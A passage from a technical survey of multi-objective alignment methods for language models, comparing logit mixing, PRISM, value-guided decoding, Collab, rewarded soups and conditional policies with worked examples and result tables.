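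For the first two rows, the researchers also had to strengthen the mixtures. Their versions of GRPO and DPO ignore the scale of the reward, so training on a combined reward moves a model about as far from the reference policy as training on a single reward. Averaging several models produces a smaller change, because unrelated changes partly cancel out. If the changes are equally large and unrelated, the average of two is about 0.7 times as large as each, and the average of sixteen is a quarter as large. To restore the original size, the researchers multiplied the average change by 1.4 for two models and by 4 for sixteen. After this correction, the mixtures achieved 83% to 100% of the reward gain. A user's weights can therefore balance the rewards correctly but still give the mixture the wrong overall strength.

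### Fitting the weights to a new reward

When the new reward is not a known combination of the old ones, Hamidieh and colleagues derive a feature from each model, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for a response to the reference policy's. They score a small sample of responses with the new reward and use linear regression to predict those scores from the features. The regression coefficients then serve as the weights for mixing the models' next-token predictions.

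The regression can also help identify predictions that are likely to fail. The researchers calculate how much of the variation in the new reward it explains on responses they did not use for fitting, and call this the coverage. They tested whether coverage predicts failure by leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the others. A prediction counted as a failure if it achieved less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained model than the reference policy was. Three of the 23 predictions with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage. Strengthening the mixture did not fix the low-coverage cases, because the other models had not learned the required change in behaviour.

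This can save computation when evaluating the new reward takes a lot of it. In one test, the new reward came from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A mixture of five models trained on smaller reward models from the same family matched the reward gain from training on the large one. Training on the large one again with a different random seed produced a model that was further from the original than the mixture was. But reward models from one family probably agree more than most, and a mixture based on reward models from other groups achieved less of the gain.

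Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether mixtures predict rare side effects of a new reward, which a small sample of responses can easily miss. They also did not test large models or long training runs. Their theory requires a KL penalty, which developers sometimes leave out.

### PRISM: training the models to be mixed

In multi-objective decoding, each model is trained separately, never on text that the mixture generates. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (July 2026), Liang, Zhong and colleagues proposed PRISM, a method that mixes the policies during training too. They argue that adding up rewards before training forces competing goals into the same update, so the model learns a compromise that serves each goal poorly.

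PRISM trains one positive policy per reward, plus a single negative policy that learns to write responses that fail on at least one reward. The next token comes from the logits

α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz₋,

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits of the positive policies and z₋ those of the negative policy. The weights α add up to 1 + γ. In one test with three rewards, γ was 0.05 and the positive weights were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting the negative policy's logits makes the tokens it prefers less likely.

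To train the negative policy, PRISM compares several responses to the same prompt. It converts each response's relative score on each reward to a number between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean. The lower this mean, the more the negative policy learns to write such a response. Suppose one response scores 0.88 on the first reward and 0.12 on the second, while another scores 0.5 on both. Both have an ordinary average of 0.5, but their geometric means are 0.32 and 0.5. A response that does very badly on one reward therefore counts as a failure even if it does very well on another.

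All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short prefix, a set of learned numbers added to the prompt. Training a positive policy changes both its prefix and the shared model. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix, so that the shared model doesn't learn to generate bad responses. The mixture generates all the training responses, so each policy learns from the kind of text the mixture will produce in use.

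PRISM also applies its rule one token at a time. Training on text that the mixture generates may correct some of the resulting errors, but Liang and colleagues don't prove this.

### PRISM's results

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with three methods that merge the rewards before each update. One adds the rewards, one multiplies them, and one, GDPO, first puts them on a common scale. On science questions, models were rewarded for answering correctly and for following a required format. The overall score averages three percentages across two tests, ScienceQA and the harder GPQA. These are the percentages of answers that are in the required format, that are correct, and that are both.

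| Model | Best alternative | PRISM, as published | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 44.96 | 62.73 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.30 | 71.34 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.71 | 69.31 | 0.6 |

An arithmetic error appears to inflate the reported gain of 8.0 points. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GPQA, the paper reports PRISM scores of 87.95% for format, 29.24% for correct answers and 25.67% for both. These average 47.6, but the paper lists the average as 58.45. Correcting it lowers PRISM's overall score to about 65.9 and its gain to about 2.6 points.

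The gain of 17.8 points is mostly due to format. The original DeepSeek model never used the required format. After training with PRISM, it used the format in 95% of ScienceQA answers and 81% of GPQA answers, compared with 80% and 26% for GDPO, the best alternative. The two methods differed much less in the share of correct answers, with 70% for PRISM and 68% for GDPO on ScienceQA, and 33% and 28% on GPQA. PRISM is clearly better here at learning two goals together, but these results are weaker evidence that it improves scientific reasoning.

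PRISM and GDPO performed similarly in a test of calling software tools. PRISM used the right format in 95.2% of cases and GDPO in 93.8%, while their accuracy under the strictest measure was 36.2% and 36.4%, respectively. PRISM also scored slightly higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness on three sets of prompts.

On the same tool test, Liang and colleagues removed parts of PRISM one at a time. Strict accuracy was 36.2% for full PRISM, 34.8% without the negative policy, 34.6% when each policy wrote its own training responses, and 34.4% when all rewards shared one positive policy. All three parts seem to help a little. But they did not compare PRISM with multi-objective decoding or parameter averaging, so it is unclear whether training the policies together is better than combining separately trained ones.

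Changing the weights after training also controls which reward the model favors. With three rewards, for correct tool calls, correct format and longer reasoning, giving any one of them a weight of 0.55 produced the best result on that measure. In one example, a user asks for two cinema tickets. The model calls the function that buys tickets when most of the weight is on correctness, but when most of it is on format, the model writes a well-formed call to the wrong function, one that looks up showtimes.

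### Image generators

Diffusion models, the kind of image generator that *DeRaDiff* works with, have no tokens. The rule instead combines the normal distributions from which the models draw each step. If these have means μ₁, μ₂ and so on and variances σ₁², σ₂² and so on, their weighted product is a normal distribution with

1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + w₂/σ₂² + …
μ = σ² × (w₁μ₁/σ₁² + w₂μ₂/σ₂² + …).

Suppose that for one pixel, the first model has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5. With equal weights, the combined mean is 2, closer to the second model's mean because that model has the smaller variance.

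Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) prove in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that this combination is exact if the models are optimal for a different training objective, which scores each step by the expected reward if the original model, without any reward training, completes the remaining steps. The expected values of all the rewards are then based on the same future behaviour, so they can be added without the usual error.

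The drawback is that each step does not account for how the reward-trained models will behave later. In the penalised route example at equal weights, this objective sends the vehicle to the junction on 60% of trips if the middle road exists and on 27% if it does not. The correct shares for the original objective are 80% and 27%. The new objective therefore avoids the useless trips to the junction caused by multiplying ordinary policies step by step, but the vehicle takes the middle road too rarely.

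Zhang and colleagues note that they generate images with the same procedure as *DeRaDiff*, so their contribution is the new objective and the proof. They tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with one model trained to match the prompt and another trained for aesthetic quality. Each entry below gives the prompt-matching score, then the aesthetic score.

| Weight on matching the prompt | Product of distributions | Averaged parameters |
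|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 and 0.52 | 0.24 and 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 and 0.26 | 0.38 and 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 and 0.02 | 0.65 and −0.12 |

The original model scored 0.22 and −0.15. The product did at least as well as parameter averaging on both measures at every weighting. The prompts mostly asked for objects in unusual colours, such as a pink banana, so the results may not hold for other kinds of image.

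Hamidieh and colleagues keep the usual objective, which scores only the finished image. Their formula averages the models' predictions of that image and adds a correction that favours noisy images from which the models would produce similar results. This correction plays the same role as the overlap between policies in the route example. They omit it because it is hard to calculate. In their experiment, mixtures that excluded one model still reproduced its visible effects, such as stronger colours and a blurred background. But they fitted the weights to the excluded model's predictions, so the experiment shows that a mixture can imitate a trained model, but not that it can predict one from the reward alone.

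### Memory, speed and tokenizers

Running several models takes more memory and computation than running one. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so three separate copies need 42 gigabytes. The program also has to run all three for every token, which triples the computation, though the user may not notice a delay if they run at the same time on separate hardware. Generating an image with the two image models of Zhang and colleagues took 10.14 seconds instead of 5.08.

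Shi and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the memory and computation required. The first is to store one base model and a small adapter (a set of extra parameters that changes the model's behaviour) for each reward. This saves memory, but the program still has to process each token once per adapter. The second is to train only small models and use them to steer a large one. The program takes the large model's logits, adds the weighted logits of the small trained models, and subtracts those of the small untrained model. This assumes that a change learned by a small model also suits the large one.

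PRISM's prefixes use almost no memory, and the program can process all the policies as one batch. Liang and colleagues measured the following times with Qwen2.5-3B on eight H800 processors.

| Method | Policies per token | Seconds per response | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 1 | 2.01 | 63.74 GB |
| PRISM, two rewards | 3 | 2.04 | 63.74 GB |
| PRISM, three rewards | 4 | 2.12 | 63.74 GB |

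The extra delay is at most about 5%, but the researchers note that computation and memory grow with the number of policies. Peak memory was equal, probably because the serving software had reserved a fixed amount in advance. On a busy server, the extra policies would use capacity that could otherwise serve other users.

Another option is to merge several models into one before using them. Xie and colleagues merged models that steer another model's predictions. In most of their tests with pairs of rewards, a merged model gave nearly the same trade-offs as running the separate models and adding their outputs.

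Logits can be added only if the models share a tokenizer. If one model treats "harmless" as a single token and another splits it into "harm" and "less", there is no matching pair of logits to add. The models can otherwise differ in size and design, as the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Tülu models do. Parameter averaging, by contrast, requires the same architecture.

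## Guiding a language model with a value estimate for each reward

Adding logits requires a separately trained language model for each reward. A developer can instead keep one base language model unchanged and steer it with a value model trained for each reward. A reward model scores finished answers, while a value model predicts the final score from a partial answer. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as estimating how promising the partial answer is. The system then combines the predictions using the user's weights. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar arrangement, with a frozen base model, one model per goal that scores partial text, and a list of weights from the user.

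### Weighted predictions as successor features

For each possible next token z, the program adds z to the text so far and predicts the final score on every reward. It then picks the next token with

probability of z ∝ base model's probability of z × exp(λ × w·V(text + z)),

where V is the list of predicted scores and λ sets how strongly they steer the text. The following table applies the formula to the question about a locked door, with invented predictions and λ = 1.

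| First token | Base model | Predicted helpfulness and harmlessness | Guided at (0.5, 0.5) | Guided at (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 50% | 4 and 0 | 33% | 65% |
| Call | 30% | 3 and 3 | 54% | 32% |
| Sorry | 20% | 0 and 4 | 13% | 2% |

This method applies Q = ψ·w to text, with V(text + z) as the base model's ψ for the token z. Using new weights requires no training. The weights can also change during generation, as in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which protects the worst-served goal.

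If the predictions are exact, the guided model earns at least as much weighted reward as the base model, because every step shifts probability towards tokens with higher values. But the predictions assume that the base model will finish the answer without guidance. In the penalised route example, suppose the base model is the reference policy. After c, it earns (8, 0), (0, 8) or (7, 7) with equal probability, so c has a value of (5, 5). At equal weights c scores 5, the same as a and b. With or without guidance, the vehicle therefore goes to the junction on 60% of trips, however large λ is. The correct policy goes there on 80% of trips when β = 1 and on nearly all of them when β is close to 0.

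### Controlled decoding

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried two ways to train a value model, which they call a prefix scorer. In the first, based on an earlier method called FUDGE, the base model writes complete responses and the scorer learns to predict each response's final reward from every partial version of it. The second, CD-Q, uses the Bellman equation. Its training target for a partial response is the average of the scorer's predictions for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the base model has a 70% chance of adding a token with a predicted score of 1 and a 30% chance of adding one with a predicted score of 0, the target is 0.7. The FUDGE target varies more because it is the score of whichever response the base model happened to write.

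The researchers also tried two ways to use the scorer. The tokenwise version follows the formula above. In the blockwise version, the base model writes K alternative continuations of, say, 32 tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest predicted score, then repeats the process. Blocks can partly overcome the limitation in the route example. If a block covers both steps, the vehicle compares complete routes, and at least one of six random draws takes the middle road 74% of the time.

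Most of the experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, for both the base model and the scorer. When the reward was the length of the response, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 did about as well as writing 50 complete responses and keeping the best. For helpfulness and harmlessness, treated as a single reward, tokenwise guidance brought little improvement over ordinary training methods. Blockwise guidance improved responses substantially but did not match choosing among complete ones. A likely reason is that the scorers were less accurate than the reward model they had learned from. On held-out pairs of finished responses, they picked the one that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

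Mudgal and colleagues combined rewards in only one experiment. Guiding the model towards helpfulness and harmlessness made its responses longer, so they added the length scorer with a negative weight. This kept the length near its original level, but the responses won fewer comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment shows that the weights can be changed without retraining, although length is an unusually easy reward to predict.

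The scorers also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, so their predictions apparently remained useful for continuations by a different model. On these models, blockwise CD-Q did about as well as choosing among complete responses.

### How far PAD relies on successor features

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, present their method as an application of successor features. They write a user's reward as w·φ, derive Q = w·ψ and cite a version of the bound on GPI's loss. However, they train a single reward model, based on Llama-3-8B, on comparisons between responses. Its features for a token are log-ratios of the token's probability after training to its probability before. They first set all the weights in w to 1 and train the features. They then freeze the features and train an extra output layer to predict w from a written description of the user's preference, such as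 "expert and comprehensive".

To write a response, the program takes the base model's ten most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest

log of the base model's probability + β × w·φ.

This is similar to steering a large model by adding a small trained model's logits and subtracting those of its untrained version. PAD does not learn ψ by temporal differences, store several policies, or take a maximum over them. The bound on GPI's loss requires that maximum, so it doesn't apply to the method Chen and colleagues tested.

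The derivation also assumes that one fixed set of features gives the best policy for every w, although ψ is defined for a single policy. If policies A and B supplied the features in the penalised route example, PAD's assumption would amount to multiplying their probabilities at each step, which would again cause useless trips to the junction when there is no middle road. So PAD takes the form of its reward from successor features, but not their method for valuing a policy or their guarantee.

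In their main experiment, the researchers steered a version of Llama-3-8B towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They report that steering towards one goal at a time with PAD raised the average reward from 0.32 to 1.28, and that GPT-4 chose the resulting responses over the base model's 84% of the time. The table shows the average rewards when steering towards all three goals at once.

| Prompts | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humour | Average |
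|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | Base model | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.93 | 0.32 |
| P-Soups | Added logits | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| P-Soups | PAD | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| HelpSteer2 | Base model | 0.56 | 0.50 | −0.56 | 0.17 |
| HelpSteer2 | Added logits | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| HelpSteer2 | PAD | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

PAD has a higher average than adding logits on both sets of prompts, but almost all of this advantage comes from humour. On the HelpSteer2 prompts, its responses were less helpful than the base model's. As the steering strength β increased, helpfulness and harmlessness first rose and then fell.

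PAD has a practical advantage over adding the logits of single-reward models, because users can describe preferences that were not among its training goals. For eight combinations of traits such as expert, informative and creative, GPT-4 judged PAD's responses better than the base model's more often than it did for two alternative methods, one of which put the preference in the prompt. The same trained reward model also improved Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. With a chat version of Llama 2, it raised helpfulness and harmlessness but lowered humour, which left the average reward almost unchanged.

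### MAVIS and repeated training

MAVIS, by Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), is closer to the original idea. It uses a small value model for each reward, combines their predictions using the user's weights, and adjusts the base model's probabilities accordingly. The researchers train the value models in rounds, with an algorithm designed to improve the guided policy each time. They report better trade-offs than they got by combining separately fine-tuned models or by training a single value model that receives the weights as input.

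Repeated rounds can fix the problem in the route example. At equal weights, the first guided policy takes the middle road on 91% of its visits to the junction. If the next value models learn from this policy and subtract its KL penalty, c has a value of 6 instead of 5, and the vehicle goes to the junction on 80% of trips, which is the correct share.

However, these values are correct only for equal weights, because they came from a policy built for those weights. If each value model instead learns the value of the best policy for its own reward, the weighted sum overestimates c, as averaging optimal action values does. No fixed set of value models can avoid this problem in general, because their weighted sum changes linearly with the weights, while the best achievable value curves upwards.

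### Collab: switching between whole models

The methods described so far guide a single base model. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) instead uses several models that other developers have already trained, and chooses among them at every token. It requires only a target reward, which could be a weighted sum of features, and no information about the rewards those models were trained on.

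| | GPI | Collab |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Policies with their successor features | Complete language models |
| Candidates | Every available action | About ten tokens from each model |
| Score of a candidate | Expected weighted reward if policy i continues to the end | Expected target reward if model j finishes the response, minus α times model j's KL divergence from the reference policy at this token |
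| Choice | Highest score under any policy | Highest score under any model |

With α = 0 and exact scores, Collab is GPI with fewer candidates. If each model on its own would always write its most likely token, and that token is among the candidates, GPI's guarantee applies, so Collab gets at least as much reward as the best single model. Given policies A and B and equal weights, Collab would never go to the junction, and neither would GPI.

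With the KL penalty, the guarantee can fail. The proof assumes, as part of the definition, that the combined policy's penalised score is at least as high as every model's. But suppose α = 1. At one token, model 1 would go on to earn 10 with a penalty of 1, and model 2 would earn 9.1 with no penalty, so Collab follows model 2. At the next token, model 2 has a penalty of 1, while model 1 would now earn 8.2 with none, so Collab switches back. It ends up with 8.2, although model 1 alone would have earned 10, because each switch gives up 0.9 in reward to avoid a penalty of 1.

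Estimating the scores is the larger practical problem. Measuring them directly would require each model to finish the response many times for every candidate token. GPI can lose up to twice the estimation error at every step, so an error of 0.01 allows a total loss of 4 points of reward over 200 tokens. Like GPI, Collab favours candidates whose scores are too high, and with two models and ten tokens each, any of twenty scores could be overestimated. The best switching rule would also account for later switches, but this takes too much computation. Chakraborty and colleagues instead assume that the chosen model will finish the response, and they call the resulting value a "crude proxy".

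### Collab's results

Chakraborty and colleagues tested seven set-ups, each with two open models of about 7 billion parameters from the Zephyr, Starling and Dolphin families. A reward model based on Mistral 7B supplied the target reward. They compared Collab with two alternatives. The first used an earlier method to guide each model alone towards the same target. The second sampled complete responses from the individual models and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 rated the responses to 300 prompts. The table shows how often Collab won or tied.

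| Collab compared with | Questions and dialogue (four set-ups) | Helpfulness and harmlessness (three set-ups) |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 60–72% | 57–64% |
| Second model alone | 55–67% | 59–72% |
| Best complete response | 61–69% | 50–74% |

Because ties count in Collab's favour, a score slightly above 50% does not show an advantage. In the set-up where Collab scored 50%, the best complete response won outright half the time, so Collab was at most equal to it. In the other set-ups, the results mostly favour Collab.

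The researchers also report an average reward up to 1.56 times that of the best earlier method. Like the percentage gains for multi-objective decoding, this ratio depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In their charts, zero is the lowest reward observed.

Switching worked poorly between two similar models and better between different ones, and increasing the number of different models raised the reward. One published example used the question of how many eggs 9 chickens lay in 9 days if 1.5 chickens lay 1.5 eggs in 1.5 days. One model answered 81, while Collab gave the correct answer, 54. Like GPI, Collab can produce behaviour that none of its models would produce alone, although one selected example doesn't show how often this happens.

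### One process reward model for several kinds of goal

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, such as a line of a mathematical solution. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, trained such models both for goals that a program can check, such as a correct final answer in mathematics, and for goals that can't be checked this way, such as helpfulness.

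For mathematics, the target value of a step is the step's own score plus a discounted bonus, which depends on how many of several completions from that step are correct. Suppose a step scores 1 and lies three steps before the end, half of the completions are correct, and γ = 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 1.36. For how engaging a solution is, a language model rates the completions. In tutoring conversations, where completions would need a real student, it rates the unfinished conversation directly. For general questions, an ordinary reward model scores the partial answer. These last two scores rate the text so far and don't explicitly predict how it will end.

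At each step, the base model generates several candidates, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the results on mathematics problems.

| Guidance | Correct answers | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy of the step | 76.3% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy, including the predicted outcome | 79.9% | 45.5% |
| Engagement | 70.1% | 71.9% |

Adding the predicted outcome raised accuracy by a further 3.6 points, which supports using values instead of scores for the current step alone. In the tutoring conversations, guidance towards accuracy reduced engagement from 33.8% to 26.6%, although Shen and colleagues write that the other goals stayed close to their original levels. The model was also guided towards only one goal in each test, so the results don't show how well weighted sums of the scores would work.

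The researchers then trained a single process reward model on seven goals: accuracy and engagement in mathematics, the same two in tutoring, and helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness in general answers. On every goal, it did better than the base model but worse than the process reward model specialised for that goal. Its advantage over the specialised models is that only one model has to be trained and stored instead of seven.

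### When guidance works better than training

Shen and colleagues conclude that guiding a model as it writes helps most with goals a program can check, while training helps most with subjective goals. They compared guidance with their own form of logit mixing, in which one language model has a separate output layer, or head, for each goal. Training the heads raised accuracy in mathematics from 71.1% to 73.5%, a smaller gain than guidance produced. Training did better than guidance on engagement, where the engagement head scored 88.4%.

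The results for general answers fit this conclusion less well. Guidance raised the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.47, while training raised it only to 0.37. But reward models both guided and scored these answers, so part of the gain may come from text that reward models score higher even though it is no more honest.

Combining the methods worked better than either alone. With both heads weighted equally and guidance towards accuracy, the model solved 80.0% of the mathematics problems and kept engagement at 85.5%.

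Other evidence supports guidance for problems with checkable answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning attempts and used it to select blocks of text generated by DeepSeek models. Combined with a weighted vote among the final answers, this method made better use of extra computation than a simple majority vote or picking the best of several complete answers.

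Guidance cannot help if the base model never proposes a good continuation. In PRISM's science test, for example, the DeepSeek model never used the required format before training, so choosing among its samples would probably not have helped.

### Cost per token

The published measurements come from different hardware and tasks, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Method | Time without and with it | Memory without and with it |
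|---|---|---|
| PAD | 120 s and 256 s | 17.0 GB and 34.0 GB |
| Process-reward guidance, five candidates per step | 9.7 s and 39.1 s | not reported |
| Mixing the logits of two heads | 9.3 s and 10.5 s | 14.6 GB and 15.6 GB |

PAD roughly doubles time and memory, as would running a second full model after the first and adding their logits. Heads need far less because they share almost all of their computation. Process-reward guidance took four times as long as sampling without it, even after Shen and colleagues sped it up by reusing earlier computation. Without that reuse, it took 165 seconds.

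Small value models can take less computation than separate full models, but this depends on how they score candidates. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters run, counting repeated runs. Running three language models with 7 billion parameters each uses 21 billion parameters per token. Running one of them with three value models of 1 billion each uses only 10 billion if every value model scores all possible next tokens at once, but 37 billion if the value models have to score ten candidates separately. Xie and colleagues therefore trained their value models to predict the future reward for every possible next token at once.

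## Averaging parameters, or giving one model the weights as input

Adding logits requires running several language models for every token, while two other approaches run only one. The first averages the parameters of separately trained models, and the second trains a single model to follow whatever reward weights it receives as input.

### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues call the first approach rewarded soups. A developer takes one pre-trained model and trains a separate copy on each reward. When a user supplies weights, the program computes

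θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …,

where θᵢ lists all the parameters of the model trained on reward i, and the coefficients λ are non-negative and sum to 1. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful model and 0.6 in the harmless one, it becomes 0.4 at equal coefficients. The simplest choice is to set the coefficients equal to the user's weights. A developer with some sample prompts can also try several sets of coefficients and keep the one that earns the most weighted reward.

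Personalised soups, by Jang and colleagues, applies the same averaging to two-way choices. For a user who wants expert, brief and friendly answers, it averages the parameters of the three models trained on those preferences. But with ten such choices, each model would contribute only a tenth of the change it had learned, so its effect could be weak.

### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can destroy what both have learned. Suppose a network multiplies its input by q and then by k. A network with q = 2 and k = 3 and another with q = −2 and k = −3 both multiply their input by 6, but averaging their parameters gives q = 0 and k = 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Shi and colleagues point out the same problem in attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate tokens to one another. Reversing the signs of two parameter matrices in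 such a layer leaves its output unchanged but can badly damage the model produced by averaging it with another.

Models that start from the same pre-trained parameters usually stay close enough to avoid this. If one moves in a straight line from the parameters of one fine-tuned model to those of another, performance tends to stay good all the way. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Rame and colleagues extended the idea to several rewards, with the condition that for every reward R and all coefficients,

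R(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂) ≥ λ₁R(θ₁) + λ₂R(θ₂).

Suppose the helpful model scores 1 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and the harmless model scores the reverse. At equal coefficients, the condition requires the averaged network to score at least 0.6 on both. Flipping a coin between the two models for each response would also give 0.6 on average, so the condition means averaging the parameters is never worse than picking a model at random.

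Rame and colleagues present this as a working hypothesis, because linear mode connectivity is an empirical finding that theory does not fully explain, and it does not hold for networks trained from scratch. Their second hypothesis is that for every weighting of the rewards, some average of the parameters is as good as any model the same training procedure could produce. They prove this approximately in a simplified case, where each reward falls with the square of the distance from its best parameters and all the rewards share the same axes.

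### Summarisation and other tests against retraining

To test these hypotheses, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared averages of the two single-reward models with models retrained on a range of weightings. They made the same comparison for image captioning, using two standard measures of similarity to captions written by people. The table shows the area between each method's results and an ideal point. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a row.

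| Task | Averaged parameters | Retrained for each weighting |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Averaging was about 8% worse on news and about level on the other two tasks, but it needed only two training runs. It beat retraining in a test with image generators and did slightly worse at equal weights with a simulated walking robot. In all these tests, the averaged networks scored at least as high as the straight line between the two original models' scores, as the first hypothesis predicts.

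For captions, Rame and colleagues also tried averaging the models' predictions instead of their parameters. This worked better but took twice the computation. In later experiments with Llama 2, Shi and colleagues similarly reported a 12.8% advantage for adding logits over averaging parameters.

### When the best policy is not an average

Shi and colleagues prove that, for the KL penalty and most of the alternatives they consider, there are networks, rewards and weightings for which no average of the optimal single-reward models' parameters gives an optimal policy. The theorem doesn't establish how common these cases are. They add that even when the best policy is an average, its coefficients may differ from the user's weights.

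Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with just two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). The table shows several ways to choose the parameters for a user who weights the two rewards equally.

| Method | Parameters | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average with coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
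| Average with the best coefficients, 0.29 and 0.71 | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Average of two models trained on mixed rewards | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| Optimum | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

The second reward falls four times as fast as the first when y moves away from its best value, so a good compromise must have y closer to −1 than to 1. The parameters of a model trained on one reward show where that reward is highest, but not how steeply it falls. Better averaging coefficients recover only part of the loss, because the optimum is not on the straight line between (1, 1) and (3, −1), where every average lies.

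To remedy this, Xie and colleagues propose training the models on mixed weightings, here (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and averaging their parameters, as the third row shows. Both models then reflect the steepness of both rewards. With more than two rewards, each model is trained with a large weight on one reward and equal small weights on the rest. The method does worse when a user's preferences are extreme. As when adding logits, a user who cares only about the first reward needs the coefficients 3 and −2, which here give the parameters (1, 0.06). The ordinary method would use the first single-reward model, which is exactly right at (1, 1).

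The results of Rame and colleagues came before the theorem but are still the best reply to it. They show that averages can come close to retraining on real tasks, even though nothing guarantees it, and that for captions, setting the coefficients equal to the user's weights was close to optimal. But Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Evolutionary Soups*, that this choice lost up to 24.7% of the attainable weighted reward on a summarisation task. They also argue that the best coefficients depend on the prompt, since safe and risky questions offer different trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method therefore uses a small network to choose coefficients for each layer based on the text.

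Averaging becomes riskier as the models become more different. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that very different single-reward models can merge into one that does poorly on every reward. Averaging can also fail with coefficients outside the usual range. When Shi and colleagues used coefficients of 5 and −4, the averaged model repeated a single word, while adding the same models' predictions still produced fluent text.

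### Conditional Language Policy

The second approach is to train on many weightings from the start, as universal successor features approximators do for action values. In 2024, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, in *Conditional Language Policy*, combined this with parameter averaging. Their method, CLP, keeps one set of parameters per reward. In each round of training, the program

1. draws a random weighting w and a strength for the KL penalty,
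2. averages the parameter sets using w, and mixes in more of the reference policy's parameters if the penalty is strong,
3. writes a response with the resulting network,
4. scores the response by its weighted reward minus the penalty, and
5. adjusts the parameter sets to make responses with high scores more likely.

CLP uses the user's weights to average parameter sets, as rewarded soups does, but it also trains the averaged networks, which rewarded soups never does. For example, the network averaged at (0.5, 0.5) generates responses during training and is updated on their scores under the same weights, so the parameter sets are trained to work in combination.

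Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three possible responses, whose two rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Without a KL penalty, one single-reward model always gives the first response and the other always gives the second. The third is best when the rewards are weighted equally, but neither model has learned to give it. Rewarded soups failed on this problem and CLP solved it. Adding logits can find the third response if the models were trained with a KL penalty, but not otherwise, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it cannot produce new behaviour at all. Averaging parameters is guaranteed to do the same only if the models differ just in their last linear layer, because the two methods are then equivalent, as Shi and colleagues note.

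CLP also avoids the main error of adding logits token by token, because it trains on the score of the complete response.

The main experiments used small T5 models to summarise news articles. The rewards measured factual consistency, similarity to a reference summary, and general quality. With three rewards and 13 weightings, rewarded soups did better when only one reward counted, because they then use a model trained for that reward alone. CLP did consistently better at the weightings in between. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared summaries, CLP's won 4.9 percentage points more often than those of rewarded soups.

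Keeping a full set of parameters for each reward takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues found that keeping only the attention parameters separate gave nearly the same results with about 20% of the additional memory that full sets need. Giving each reward only its own last layer saved more memory, but the user's weights then had little effect on the summaries. Drawing more of the training weightings near the extremes widened the range of behaviour but sometimes made the trade-offs slightly worse.

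### Putting the weights in the prompt

A model can also receive the weights as text, for example "helpfulness 0.7, harmlessness 0.3" before the user's question. During training, the numbers vary and the rewards are weighted to match. This prompt-based conditioning adds no parameters, and one network can serve users with different weights at the same time. But the model has to learn what the numbers mean, and Wang and colleagues found that it often learned this slowly. Its responses began to follow the weights after about 60,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 for CLP. A model with 60 million parameters gave almost the same results for every weighting, while one with 770 million varied much more. In their tests, prompt-based conditioning mostly gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups, but changing the weights changed the summaries less than with CLP.

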